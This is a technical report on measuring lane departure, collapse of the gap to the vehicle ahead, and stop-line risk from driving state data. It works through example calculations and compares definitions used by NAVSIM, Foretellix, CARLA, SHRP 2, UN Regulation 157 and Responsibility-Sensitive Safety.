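# Measuring lane departure, front-gap collapse and stop-line risk from driving state data

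## What the state data contain and what a safety predicate is

Driving state data are numerical records of each vehicle's position, heading and speed over time, along with the lane layout and the state of the traffic lights. They come from driving simulators or from companies that develop self-driving cars, which derive them from sensor recordings made on real roads. These records are enough to compute whether a car is leaving its lane, losing its gap to the vehicle in front, or approaching a stop line too fast to stop. No camera images or object-recognition software are needed. Lane departure is an established term in road safety. This report also uses two working terms. Front-gap collapse means that a gap shrinks within seconds from acceptable to barely recoverable, and stop-line risk means that stopping would require harder braking than a set limit allows.

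A structured state records one traffic scene at one moment. The vehicle whose safety is in question is the ego vehicle, and the nearest vehicle ahead on its path is the lead vehicle. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical set of such records, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which covers more than 100,000 stretches of real traffic, each 20 seconds long, from six American cities. Ten times a second, the dataset gives the centre, heading, length, width, height and velocity of a box around each vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist. Position and heading together make up the road user's pose. A flag marks the moments when the sensors had no measurement because the object was hidden or out of range. The map traces lane centres, lane lines and road edges as chains of points half a metre apart. For each traffic light,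 the dataset gives its state and the lanes it controls.

That list omits some things a safety calculation needs, including acceleration and stop lines. Acceleration can be estimated by dividing the change in speed between two records by the time between them, but this magnifies errors. If the records are a tenth of a second apart and one speed is wrong by 0.1 m/s, the acceleration is wrong by 1 m/s². Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset*, had to reconstruct stop lines from the points where the lanes through an intersection begin.

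### Simulated states and recorded states

In a simulator the state is exact because the program itself moves the vehicles. CARLA renders realistic 3D surroundings and simulates a car's sensors, and *CommonRoad-Game* (Bi and Wang, 2026) classes it as a high-fidelity simulator. *MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) gives up photorealistic images for speed. It builds road networks from standard blocks or imports real maps, and one line of code returns the state of any object in the scene.

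Waymo's *Waymax* loads a recorded scene from the Open Motion Dataset and lets the ego vehicle depart from its recorded motion. The surrounding vehicles either repeat their recorded motion or adjust their speed according to a car-following model. Vehicles that repeat their recorded motion do not respond to changes in the scene, and Waymo shows an example in which they drive through a stopped car. A collision in a replayed run may therefore be an artefact of the replay.

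The states in a log are estimates. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) presents nuPlan, a log of 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, with a map that includes stop lines. Software labelled the other road users after the drives, placing each box using both earlier sensor data and later data that a car would not have while driving. Waymo labelled its dataset in the same way. When Ettinger and colleagues checked the Waymo boxes on five recordings, the position errors were about as large as those of human labellers.

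Even when the boxes are accurate, the recorded motion may not be. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (Zhang, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compares the Waymo records with helicopter footage of driverless taxis in Phoenix. The Waymo data underrepresented short headways and abrupt decelerations, the events that a front-gap measure depends on. Smoothing during labelling is a plausible cause, but the comparison cannot isolate it because the helicopter footage dates from 2023, the Waymo data date from before 2021, and the cities and driving software differ. The helicopter measurements of the spacing between two vehicles also had errors, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 m, and the analysis corrects for these statistically.

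Traffic-light states are the weakest part of the logs. Yan and colleagues found that 71.7% of the signal states in the Waymo data were missing or unknown. They filled the gaps and corrected suspect entries by inferring the colour from how vehicles moved, and the apparent rate of red-light running fell from 15.7% to 2.9%. Some of that fall results from the method itself, which looks for signal states under which most vehicles obey the light. nuPlan also infers signal states from motion, labelling a light green if vehicles move through the intersection and red if they slow or stand before it. A driver who runs a red light on an empty road could therefore be recorded as passing on green, and a measure of stop-line risk would miss the violation.

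Map errors are rarer but can be just as misleading. In *GPUDrive*, Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues (2024) found that some parking lot exits in the Waymo data were labeled as impassable road edges. Such errors made roughly 2% of the destinations in their simulator unreachable, and a car that used one of these exits would count as having left the road.

### Why leave perception out

A self-driving car must find the other vehicles and the lane lines with its sensors (perception) and then decide how to drive (planning). If it ends up too close to the vehicle in front, either step may have failed. When the state is supplied directly, the fault lies in the driving decision or in how the car carried it out. Karnchanachari and colleagues gave a similar reason for labelling nuPlan after the drives, which let them evaluate planning with very little perception noise. This approach does not measure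 the risk that real perception would add.

The other reason is that dangerous moments are rare, so a test needs many runs, and runs without camera images take less computation. In 2021 MetaDrive reached up to 300 frames per second on an ordinary PC. GPUDrive, which simulates many scenes in parallel on a graphics processor, generates more than a million steps per second. *PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reported up to 300,000 steps per second for the complete process of training a driving program, against about 50,000 for GPUDrive measured the same way. Faster simulators can have less detailed maps, though. GPUDrive as released had road lines but no well-defined lanes, which are needed to compute a car's distance from the middle of its lane.

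### From a position on the map to a position in the lane

Map coordinates are a poor basis for questions about lanes, because the same pair of numbers means something different on every road. Lane coordinates replace them with two distances. The first, s, is the distance along the lane's centre line to the point nearest the vehicle. The second, d, is the sideways offset of the vehicle from that point. If the nearest point has map position (x₀, y₀) and the lane runs there in direction θ, the offset of a vehicle at (x, y) is

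d = −sin θ · (x − x₀) + cos θ · (y − y₀),

which is positive to the left of the lane's direction.

A car starts with the following values. In one version of the scene, it follows a slower vehicle. In a second, there is no lead vehicle and a stop line lies ahead.

| Quantity | Starting value |
|---|---|
| Ego vehicle | 4.8 m long, 1.9 m wide |
| Lane width | 3.5 m |
| Ego speed | 15 m/s (54 km/h) |
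| Position of the ego vehicle's centre | 0.4 m left of the lane centre |
| Ego heading | 2 degrees left of the lane direction |
| Lead vehicle (first version only) | 25 m ahead, bumper to bumper, at 9 m/s |

Suppose the lane runs at 30 degrees to the map's x axis, the nearest point on the centre line is (100, 50) and the centre of the car is at (99.8, 50.35). The formula gives an offset of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.866 × 0.35, or 0.40 m to the left. The car's heading on the map is 32 degrees, so its heading relative to the lane is 32 − 30 = 2 degrees, as in the table. Its velocity of 15 m/s has components of 15 × cos 2° = 14.99 m/s along the lane and 15 × sin 2° = 0.52 m/s towards the left line.

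Comparisons between sources can go wrong if the sources use different sign conventions or measure position from different points on the car. In *Beyond Lanes* (2026), a study of vehicle trajectories in disordered traffic, positive offsets lie to the right. Bi and Wang had to convert positions between two planning programs because one used the rear axle and the other the centre of the vehicle. In a car with 2.8 m between its axles, those points are about 1.4 m apart, so without conversion the distance to a stop line is off by about 1.4 m. At a heading of 2 degrees, the sideways offset changes by only 5 cm.

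A car's footprint is the rectangle it covers on the road, which can be calculated from its centre, heading, length and width. For a car of length L and width W whose heading differs from the lane's by an angle ψ, the front left corner lies at d + (L/2) sin ψ + (W/2) cos ψ. In the example this is 0.40 + 0.08 + 0.95 = 1.43 m left of the centre line, over a metre further out than the car's centre.

### Measures, predicates, margins and outcomes

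A measure is a number computed from the state, such as the offset d or the front gap, which is the distance from the ego vehicle's front bumper to the lead vehicle's rear bumper. A predicate is a yes-or-no condition that compares one or more measures with thresholds. Lin, Li and Althoff (2022), in *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates*, write the general form as α(ω) > 0, where ω contains the states of the ego vehicle and other relevant vehicles, and α is a function that includes the threshold and turns those states into a single number. If a car counts as badly centred when its centre is more than an illustrative 0.5 m from the centre line, α is |d| − 0.5. For the example car, α is −0.1, so the predicate is false.

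The margin is the signed distance between the measure and its threshold, and it is positive while the condition for safety holds. Here it is 0.1 m. The margin distinguishes a car 0.49 m off centre from one 0.02 m off centre, while the predicate returns "no" for both. When a predicate names a hazard, as lane departure does, it becomes true as the margin falls below zero. Much of the literature instead defines the predicate as the safe condition, so that true means safe, and calls the signed degree of satisfaction "robustness". *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 19 formal driving rules, gives each logical rule a violation score that is positive when the rule is breached.

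An outcome is the event that a safety predicate should predict, either a collision or the vehicle leaving the road. Outcomes and predicates need separate definitions because a predicate can be true for a whole journey without an accident, and an accident can happen while the predicate is false.

Many of these methods grew out of attempts to make traffic law machine-readable. German law requires drivers to keep a "sufficient distance" from the vehicle ahead, enough to stop safely even if it suddenly slows down, but does not specify a number. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll therefore split each rule into a logical form, which states when the rule applies and what it requires, and predicates, which define its terms concretely (*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, 2020). Running the rules on recorded traffic helped them find errors in the predicates.

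Small changes to a rule's definition can change the verdict. Chang and colleagues used their rules to pick the better of two trajectories and compared the choices with those of human judges. One rule requires the ego vehicle to stay on the correct side of the road. When they applied it only to the car's centre instead of its whole footprint, the preferred trajectory changed in 69 comparisons and the deciding rule changed in 171. Agreement with the human judges fell from 81.0% to 79.0%.

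### One set of rules on two datasets

A predicate that depends only on the state should work on any data that supply that state. Chouai, Okumus and Kugele (2026), in *Grounding Vision-Language Models in Driving Semantics*, test this with 83 predicates on nuPlan and on nuScenes, another log of real driving. For each dataset they wrote an interface that extracts position, heading, velocity and box size in a common form, plus map and signal data where these exist. The rules then run unchanged on both. They have fixed parameters, some of which are gap limits from a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, and a rule may use states from several consecutive moments.

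The rule for "in front of" is broader than the phrase suggests. Beyond the first two metres, an object counts as in front of a car if it lies within a corridor that extends to each side by 2.5 m plus 0.3 m for each metre of distance. For the example car, the lead vehicle's centre is about 30 m ahead, where the corridor extends about 11 m to each side, so a vehicle two lanes over would also qualify.

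The rule for "follows" is much stricter. The other vehicle must be the unique nearest one ahead on a connected path, no more than 80 m and 5 seconds away at the follower's speed, and the relation must last for at least a second. The example car is 25 m behind the lead vehicle, or 1.7 seconds at its present speed, so it counts as following once the relation has lasted a second. The time step matters for such rules because, at the framework's default of half a second between records, a car moving at 15 m/s covers 7.5 m from one record to the next.

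To check the rules, Chouai and colleagues chose 200 scenarios from each dataset and had people label relations between road users, seen from a bird's-eye view, as present, absent or ambiguous. They excluded the ambiguous cases, under 3% of the total, and computed an F1 score for each predicate. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if the rule finds most of the true cases and produces few false positives. The average score was 0.94 on nuPlan and 0.93 on nuScenes. "Follows" scored 0.98 and 0.97, and "overtakes", which depends on a longer sequence of events, scored 0.93 and 0.87. The predicate for whether a traffic light applies to a given vehicle scored 0.95 on nuPlan. It had no counterpart on nuScenes because the framework had no equivalent signal data for that dataset.

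These scores measure agreement with human labels, mainly for predicates about interactions and traffic control. The people labelled the same recorded boxes that the rules processed, so a tracking error could make both wrong. The framework's one risk predicate, which flags pairs of road users on course for a conflict, was checked for consistency and inspected visually but has no F1 score. None of the tests compared a predicate with later collisions. High agreement on "follows" shows that the rule picks out the cars that people would say are following, but identifying which of those cars will hit the vehicle in front requires data that include crashes.

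## Lane departure

A vehicle departs from its lane when it crosses the line at the lane's edge. Because a car is nearly five metres long and two metres wide, a usable definition must specify which part of it has to be across. The loosest condition is that any corner of the footprint lies beyond the line. A stricter one requires the centre point to be beyond it, and the strictest requires the whole footprint to be. On a straight road, a car that meets a stricter condition also meets the looser ones, so a car drifting steadily out of its lane meets the corner condition first and the whole-footprint condition last.

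The corner condition marks when the car starts to enter the neighbouring lane, where it can hit something. The whole-footprint condition marks a completed lane change, which is too late for a warning. The centre condition has no such physical meaning, but a program can compute it without the car's size or heading.

### Clearance

The clearance is the sideways distance left between the car and the nearest lane line. For a lane of width w, a car of width W and an offset d from the centre line, it is

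c = w/2 − W/2 − |d|.

The example car, 0.4 m left of centre in a 3.5 m lane, has a clearance of 1.75 − 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.40 m. This margin is positive while the car is inside its lane and negative once its side is over the line.

That formula treats the car as parallel to the lane. If the car's heading differs from the lane's by an angle ψ, one corner sticks out further, and the clearance for a car of length L becomes

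c = w/2 − |d| − (L/2)·|sin ψ| − (W/2)·cos ψ.

At the example car's 2 degrees this gives 0.32 m, 8 cm less than before. A 12-metre bus at the same angle would lose 21 cm. The formula uses the absolute value of the sine so that it also holds when the car points back towards the middle of its lane and its outermost corner is at the rear.

Some researchers leave out the vehicle's dimensions. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (Liu, 2026) defines lane-departure risk as the square of the ratio between the offset and half the lane width. The example car scores 0.05. When its front corner touches the lane line, its centre is 0.72 m from the lane's centre and the score is still only 0.17. The score reaches 1 only when the car's centre is on the lane line. A truck 2.5 m wide, driving parallel to the lane, would touch the line at a score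 of 0.08, so at the same score one vehicle can be over the line while another is still inside its lane.

### Time to line crossing

Two cars can have the same clearance while one drifts outwards and the other holds a steady course. Dividing the clearance by the outward sideways speed separates them:

time to line crossing = c / (v · sin ψ),

where v is the car's speed. The result is the number of seconds until the first part of the car crosses the line if its present motion continues. The example car moves sideways at 0.52 m/s, so its front left corner, 0.32 m from the line, crosses in about 0.6 s. Its centre point is 1.35 m from the line and crosses in about 2.6 s.

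The choice of reference point thus changes the time to crossing fourfold. A warning set to start one second before the crossing would already be on if that time were computed from the corner. If it were computed from the centre, the warning would start 1.6 s from now, when the corner is half a metre into the next lane.

Researchers at the Institute for Perception TNO in the Netherlands developed time to line crossing in the early 1980s. It describes how long a driver could hold the controls fixed before the car reached either edge of the lane. Godthelp, Milgram and Blaauw (1984) tested it on a straight road in an occlusion task, in which drivers chose how long to go without seeing the road. The times drivers chose corresponded closely to the computed times to line crossing.

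In *The limits of path error-neglecting in straight lane driving*, Godthelp (1988) told drivers to ignore errors in their path and correct only at the last moment when they could still comfortably avoid crossing the line. The distance from the line at which they began to correct grew roughly linearly with the car's sideways speed, so the time left was about the same over a wide range of speeds. This is a good reason to put a threshold on time rather than distance. A clearance of 0.32 m leaves the example car 0.6 s, but would leave a car drifting at 0.1 m/s more than 3 s. However, the experiment measured comfort on straight roads, not crash risk.

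Simple division assumes that the car's sideways speed stays constant, and a driver who steers changes it all the time. A better approximation uses the yaw rate r, which is how fast the car's heading turns, and the curvature κ of the lane, which is one divided by the radius of the bend. Taking left as positive, the time t to cross the left line is the smallest positive solution of

c = u·t + ½·v·(r − v·κ)·t²,

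where u is the present sideways speed. If there is no positive solution, the car will not cross. For the example car on a straight road, steering back to the right at 2 degrees per second is enough to keep the corner inside. Simple division still gives 0.6 s during such a correction.

Van Winsum and colleagues (2000), in *A comparison of different ways to approximate time-to-line crossing (TLC)*, found that while drivers stayed in their lane, the simple division gave poor estimates of the shortest time to line crossing, and a method that accounted for the car's curved path gave good ones. In two further experiments, the cars crossed the line, either because the driver was changing lanes or because an impaired driver drifted. The simple division was more accurate just before the crossing, but only over a very short time, which might be too short for a driver to respond. A program therefore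 needs the yaw rate to find near-departures in ordinary driving, but not to confirm an imminent crossing.

### Definitions in use

*Surrogates for Road Departure Crashes* (National Academies, 2013), a study from the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2) in the United States, describes candidate lane-keeping measures examined on recordings from cars with a lane-tracking camera. The simplest is the offset from the lane centre. The researchers counted an event when the offset exceeded the 95th percentile of all recorded offsets. They used only stretches with a solid line, a lane-tracking confidence of at least 70%, sideways motion towards the line and no turn signal. After each event they ignored the measure for 10 seconds so that one long excursion would not count several times. Because the threshold is a percentile, its value in metres depends on how the sampled drivers drove.

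The same study computed time to line crossing for the relevant front wheel rather than the corner of the body. Using the wheel adds less than a tenth of a second for the example car, which has 2.8 m between the axles and tyres flush with the body. A related measure, time to edge crossing, uses the outer edge of the shoulder instead of the lane line, so it is closer to leaving the road, which is an outcome rather than a lane departure. Its threshold was the 5th percentile.

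Foretellix, a company that makes software for testing automated vehicles, uses a fixed threshold. The checker in Foretellix's *Lane Departure* looks only at the two front corners and starts an interval when 15% of the vehicle's width is over the line, which is 0.29 m for the example car. The heading must also differ from the lane's by more than 0.2 degrees, and the turn signal must be off. The checker then follows the car until one of four things happens:

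- less than 5% of its width still overlaps the neighbouring lane, and the checker records a return to the lane;
- less than 5% of its width remains in the original lane, and the checker records a lane change;
- 30 seconds pass, and the checker records a timeout;
- the car does something else, such as crossing more than one lane, or the data are inconclusive, and the checker records an undefined manoeuvre.

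These limits are adjustable and can affect how a crossing is classified. If the example car kept drifting across at its present angle, it would need almost three seconds from the start of the interval to count as having changed lanes. Under the one-second timeout in a sample Foretellix configuration, the same crossing would end as a timeout.

NAVSIM, a public benchmark that scores the planned paths of driving programs on nuPlan data, measures something closer to poor centring than to lane departure. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) defines a violation as the car's centre staying more than 0.5 m from the nearest lane centre line for more than 2 seconds. An earlier version of the rule penalised any momentary deviation, and the minimum duration now allows decisive lane changes. A car that stays 0.6 m off centre violates the rule although its side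 is still 0.2 m inside the lane boundary. Lane keeping has a weight of 2 out of 16 in the driving-quality part of the score.

CARLA has no single definition of lane departure. *Driving Benchmark Performance Metrics*, which covers an early CARLA benchmark, counts an infraction when more than 40% of the vehicle's area is in another lane. The lane invasion detector in CARLA's *Sensors reference* registers an event whenever the vehicle crosses a lane marking, based on the space between the wheels. It takes the markings from the road description file, so any mismatch between that file and the simulated road produces false events. *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the rules of CARLA's current public competition, sets fixed penalties for collisions, red lights and stop signs but none for crossing a lane line. Driving off-road earns no credit for that part of the route.

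The table gives the time at which the example car would meet each condition if it held its speed and heading on a straight road with its turn signal off.

| Condition | Part of the car | Time until met |
|---|---|---|
| Any corner over the line | Front left corner | 0.6 s |
| Foretellix, 15% of width over the line | Front corners | 1.1 s |
| NAVSIM, over 0.5 m off centre for 2 s | Centre point | 2.2 s |
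| CARLA's early benchmark, 40% of area over the line | Whole footprint | 2.2 s |
| Centre over the line | Centre point | 2.6 s |
| Whole footprint over the line | Rear right corner | 4.6 s |

The same drift counts as a departure up to four seconds earlier under one condition than under another. Departure counts from different tools are not comparable unless each tool reports its reference point and threshold.

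### Intended lane changes

A rule that depends only on the lane line will count an intended lane change as a departure. The usual fix is to use the turn signal to exclude intended changes. The SHRP 2 measures left out driving with the signal on, and Foretellix's checker does not start an interval while it is on. *EPDMS Metrics*, which adapts the NAVSIM rule to the open-source driving software Autoware, ignores deviations from one second before the signal comes on until one second after it goes off. None of these rules requires the signal to match the side of the crossing, so they all miss a car that drifts left with its right signal on. Excluding a crossing only when the signal is on for that side would fix this.

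Drivers do not always signal, and some datasets, such as Waymo's, do not record turn signals for other vehicles. Without a signal, intent must be inferred from the vehicle's motion. Foretellix's sorting works only after the event, and it puts a driver who drifts all the way into the next lane in the same class as one who meant to go there. *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets* (Olleja, 2026), a doctoral thesis on how to judge automated driving against human driving, adds a threshold on sideways speed to the position threshold that current models of a competent driver use to define the start of a lane change. The speed threshold helps exclude a car that is merely near one side of its lane. It is less effective at separating drift from an intended lane change, because a five-second lane change averages 0.7 m/s sideways, not far above the example car's 0.52 m/s.

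The NAVSIM rule can flag a slow lane change and miss a fast swerve. In a 3.5 m lane, a car that changes lanes spends 2.5 m of sideways travel more than half a metre from either centre line. At 0.7 m/s that takes 3.6 s, which is a violation. Above 1.25 m/s it takes less than 2 s and passes, whether the driver is changing lanes decisively or swerving. A planned route works better than a time limit because it specifies which lane the car should be in. Autoware measures the offset from the centre line of the route, so a car that ends up in a lane outside its route remains in violation.

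### Bends, junctions and parked cars

Drivers often cut the inside of a bend on purpose. The National Academies point out that an offset threshold counts this as a loss of control. Any condition based on a corner of the car being over the line does the same. The National Academies suggest projecting the car's path one or two seconds ahead and measuring the offset there. A car that has cut the line but is steering back into its lane has a small predicted offset, while one that is still drifting has a large one. The projection requires the car's yaw rate and the curvature of the lane.

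Without those two variables, simple division can also overestimate the time to line crossing. Suppose a car is driving along the centre of its lane at 15 m/s when the lane begins to bend with a radius of 200 m. If the driver does not steer, a front corner crosses the outer line in about a second. But at the start of the bend the car's sideways speed is zero, so the computed time is infinite.

How much a crossing matters also depends on what is on the other side. The warning system in the SHRP 2 cars allowed more sideways movement when its side radar detected no barrier or vehicle nearby. In state data, the positions of neighbouring vehicles can replace the radar. The type of line also matters. Autoware's *Boundary Departure Checker* measures the distance from the sides of the vehicle's footprint only to boundaries that the vehicle cannot cross, such as a road border, and widens the footprint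 to allow for errors in the car's estimated position.

Inside a junction there may be no lane lines, and lanes from several directions overlap. A program that picks the nearest centre line can therefore choose a crossing lane. If the example car were on such a centre line but at 45 degrees to it, its front corner would be 2.4 m from the line, well outside a lane 3.5 m wide, although the driver is only turning. Foretellix warns that its checker may not start in overlapping lanes because it cannot tell which lane the car is leaving. Cao and colleagues exclude intersections from the lane-keeping rule, which avoids false violations but means that bad turns go unmeasured. Using the route is again the better fix, because it identifies the path through the junction from which the program should measure the offset.

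A car may also have to cross the line to pass a parked vehicle. CARLA's *Traffic Scenarios* include a blocked lane that the car can pass only by moving into the oncoming lane, so penalizing every crossing would lower a car's score for completing the test. Cao and colleagues do not count a program's violation if the human driver in the recording broke the same rule in the same scene. They acknowledge that this can hide real failures, since human drivers also make mistakes. The comparison is also impossible in scenes built in a simulator, where no human drove.

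A more direct test of whether a crossing is necessary is the free width left in the lane beside the obstacle, which can be computed from the state. If a parked car takes up 1.5 m of a 3.5 m lane, 2.0 m remains, which would leave the example car, at 1.9 m wide, 5 cm on each side. A rule could treat a crossing as necessary when the free width is less than the car's width plus some margin. It would still have to check for oncoming vehicles, because a necessary crossing can be badly timed.

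### Slow drift and returning to the lane

Time to line crossing is very sensitive to speed errors when the sideways speed is close to zero. A car 0.32 m from the line with a true sideways speed of 0.02 m/s would cross in 16 s. If an error raises the measured speed to 0.07 m/s, the estimated time falls below 5 s, and an error of the same size in the other direction makes the car appear to move away from the line. The inverse, speed divided by clearance, is steadier. It changes from 0.06 to 0.22 per second in the same example, and it goes to zero instead of infinity when the car stops drifting.

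Neither form is useful when a car travels along the line without moving sideways, because the time to line crossing is then infinite, however small the clearance. The heading condition from Foretellix has a similar gap. At 15 m/s, its 0.2-degree threshold corresponds to a sideways speed of 5 cm per second, so a car that drifts over the line at 4 cm per second never starts an interval. A predicate covers both cases if it is true when either the clearance or the time to line crossing is below its threshold.

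A car that is already over the line and coming back produces a different error. If its outermost corner is 0.3 m outside the lane and moving inwards at 0.5 m/s, the clearance is −0.3 m and the outward speed is −0.5 m/s. Dividing the clearance by the speed gives +0.6 s, the same as for the example car that is about to leave the lane. A program therefore has to check the sign of the clearance before dividing.

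The choice of corner also affects when a checker records a car's return to its lane. A returning car points inwards, so its rear corner comes back last. At 5 degrees, the rear corner of the example car is 0.42 m further out than the front one. Foretellix's checker uses only the front corners, so it can record a return while the rear of the car is still nearly half a metre into the next lane.

The NAVSIM rule can also penalise a recovery. In the second stage of their test, Cao and colleagues start the driving program from invented positions up to 2 m to either side of the human driver's. Ten programs scored 79 to 96 out of 100 for lane keeping from the recorded positions, and 41 to 60 from the invented ones. The rule may not be the only cause of the drop, because the second stage also uses computer-generated camera images. But a car that starts 1.5 m off centre has to move 1 m back within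 2 s to avoid a violation, so a program that steers back more gently fails. Comparing the offsets at the start and end of the excursion would distinguish a car that is returning to the centre from one that is drifting away.

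## The gap to the vehicle ahead and its collapse

A car can hit the vehicle ahead if the gap between them closes. To measure this gap from state data, a program must first decide which of the surrounding vehicles is the lead vehicle. The gap is then easy to compute by subtracting one position from the other, but if the program chose the wrong vehicle, the gap and every number based on it will be wrong.

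### Choosing the lead vehicle

The simplest rule picks the nearest vehicle ahead in the ego vehicle's lane. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) use it in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* to train a driving program in the CARLA simulator. They read every vehicle's state directly from the simulator and give the program the states of the nearest vehicles ahead and behind in its own lane and the adjacent one. If no vehicle is within range, they insert a virtual one at the edge of the range. A virtual lead vehicle travels at the maximum speed, so the ego vehicle never closes in on it.

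This rule needs a definition of being in a lane. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (Reimann, Bray and colleagues, 2024) counts a vehicle as in a lane when any part of its footprint is inside, so a vehicle that is changing lanes is in two at once. Using the centre point instead would detect the vehicle later. Suppose a car 1.9 m wide moves over at 0.7 m/s, the average for a five-second lane change. Its side enters the new lane about 1.4 s before its centre does. A program that uses the centre point would treat the lane as free during that time, while an ego vehicle at 15 m/s covers 20 m.

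The footprint rule has the opposite fault, because a vehicle that only touches the lane line counts as a lead vehicle. Reimann and colleagues limit these false alarms by counting a situation as dangerous only if the two vehicles are too close both lengthwise and sideways.

Digital maps divide roads into segments, so a vehicle 25 m ahead may be in a different lane segment although it is on the same path. The "follows" predicate of Chouai and colleagues handles this by projecting both vehicles' footprints onto a directed path that can run through up to three connections between segments. If two candidate vehicles lie within half a metre of each other along the path, the predicate treats the case as ambiguous. At a fork, the ego vehicle's planned route determines which path to use, so a car about to turn right can disregard a vehicle that has gone straight on. If a log has no route, the path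 the car later took can be used instead, but only for analysis after the event.

The corridor method finds the lead vehicle without using lanes. The program sweeps the ego vehicle's footprint forward along its expected path and picks the nearest vehicle that overlaps the swept area. This finds a parked car that juts into the lane, and it works on maps without well-defined lanes, such as the one GPUDrive had at its release. However, the result depends on the accuracy of the expected path. At the example car's heading of 2 degrees, a straight corridor would drift 0.9 m to the left over the 25 m to the lead vehicle and reach about half a metre into the next lane. On a bend with a radius of 200 m, a straight corridor 40 m long ends 4 m from the lane centre. Bending the corridor along the planned route avoids both errors. During a lane change, the ego vehicle has a lead vehicle in each lane, and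 the cautious choice is to compute the measures for both and keep the worse result.

### Four measures of the gap

The front gap runs from bumper to bumper, but state data usually give the centres of vehicles. If s and sₗ are the positions of the ego and lead vehicles' centres along the path, and L and Lₗ are their lengths, the front gap is

g = (sₗ − Lₗ/2) − (s + L/2).

If the lead vehicle in the example is also 4.8 m long, the centres are 29.8 m apart when the front gap is 25 m. A program that did not subtract the half-lengths would report a time gap of 2.0 s instead of 1.67 s. It would also calculate too late a collision time, because the cars touch when their centres are 4.8 m apart.

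The other three measures combine the gap with the ego speed v and the lead vehicle's speed vₗ.

| Measure | Formula | Example car | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front gap | g | 25 m | Both speeds |
| Time gap | g / v | 1.67 s | The lead vehicle's speed |
| Time to collision | g / (v − vₗ) | 4.2 s | Braking or acceleration by either vehicle |
| Required deceleration | (v − vₗ)² / (2g) | 0.72 m/s² | Response time, and braking by the lead vehicle |

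The time gap is the time the ego vehicle needs to reach the current position of the lead vehicle's rear bumper. For a given distance and ego speed, it is the same (here 1.67 s) whether the lead vehicle is travelling at 9 m/s, travelling at 15 m/s or stationary, although only the stationary case calls for immediate braking.

Time to collision uses the closing speed, which is 15 − 9 = 6 m/s in the example. It is undefined when the vehicles have equal speeds, however small the gap. With two cars at 15 m/s and one metre apart, the one behind would have almost no time to respond if the one in front braked. For this reason Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2022), in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, recommend combining several measures. They note that time to collision at constant speed suits car-following but is infinite for many moments at an intersection, because the model seldom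 predicts that two crossing vehicles will be in the same place at the same time. Salah, Li and Wang (2026) reviewed 56 sources in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* and likewise found no single measure that is valid everywhere. For conflicts along a lane they favour time to collision and a modified version that accounts for the vehicles' accelerations. If the example's lead vehicle starts to brake at 4 m/s², the ordinary time to collision at that instant is still 4.2 s, but the modified one is 2.3 s.

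Required deceleration follows from the distance a vehicle covers while losing speed Δv at a constant rate b, which is Δv²/(2b). The example car must lose 6 m/s relative to the lead vehicle within 25 m, which requires 36/50 = 0.72 m/s². Required deceleration also equals the closing speed divided by twice the time to collision, so two cars with the same time to collision can need very different braking. A closing speed of 24 m/s across 100 m also gives a time to collision of 4.2 s, but requires 2.9 m/s².

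*Reinterpreting Safety Thresholds as Neuron Spiking Thresholds* (Del Re, Sabry and Olaverri-Monreal, 2026) gives the formula without the factor of 2, which would put the example car at 1.44 m/s². The paper's starting threshold of 3.3 m/s² so corresponds to actual braking of 1.65 m/s².

All four measures describe the present motion. If the lead vehicle is braking at a rate aₗ and will continue to a stop, the ego vehicle can use the gap plus the distance the lead vehicle still covers. The required deceleration is then

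v² / (2·(g + vₗ²/(2aₗ))).

This holds if the lead vehicle stops before the two speeds become equal. Otherwise, the required deceleration is the lead vehicle's deceleration plus (v − vₗ)²/(2g). Both versions require the lead vehicle's acceleration, which often has to be estimated.

### Minimum distances

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which governs the approval of automated lane keeping systems, sets a minimum time gap that grows with speed. For passenger cars it is 1.0 s at 7.2 km/h, 1.5 s at 50 km/h and 1.6 s at 60 km/h, with linear interpolation between the listed speeds. The example car drives at 54 km/h, so it needs 1.54 s, or 23.1 m, and its 25 m gap complies. A heavy truck at the same speed would need 2.28 s, or 34 m, so a 25 m gap would be too short. Above 60 km/h the regulation refers to each country's law. A supplement adopted in June 2025 concerns lane changes and terminology,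 according to GlobalAutoRegs (2025), a website that tracks such rules.

The table depends only on the ego vehicle's speed, so it requires the same 23.1 m behind a stationary car as behind one that is pulling away. The regulation separately requires the system to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle. The system must also avoid hitting a lead vehicle that brakes as hard as it can, unless that vehicle has just cut in and left less than the minimum distance. The regulation defines the risk of collision as imminent if avoiding it takes braking of 5 m/s² or more. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 347/2012* (2012), on automatic emergency braking, sets a lower threshold for the start of the emergency phase, a braking demand of at least 4 m/s².

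Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a framework from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, builds the lead vehicle's braking into the distance itself. It assumes that the lead vehicle suddenly brakes at its maximum rate B. During a response time ρ the ego vehicle may still be accelerating at a rate a, and then it brakes at a moderate rate b. The minimum distance is

v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)²/(2b) − vₗ²/(2B),

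or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance the ego vehicle covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the lead vehicle. With a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of 2 m/s², own braking of 4 m/s² and lead braking of 8 m/s², the example gives 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 5.1 = 34.7 m. The car is almost 10 m short of that.

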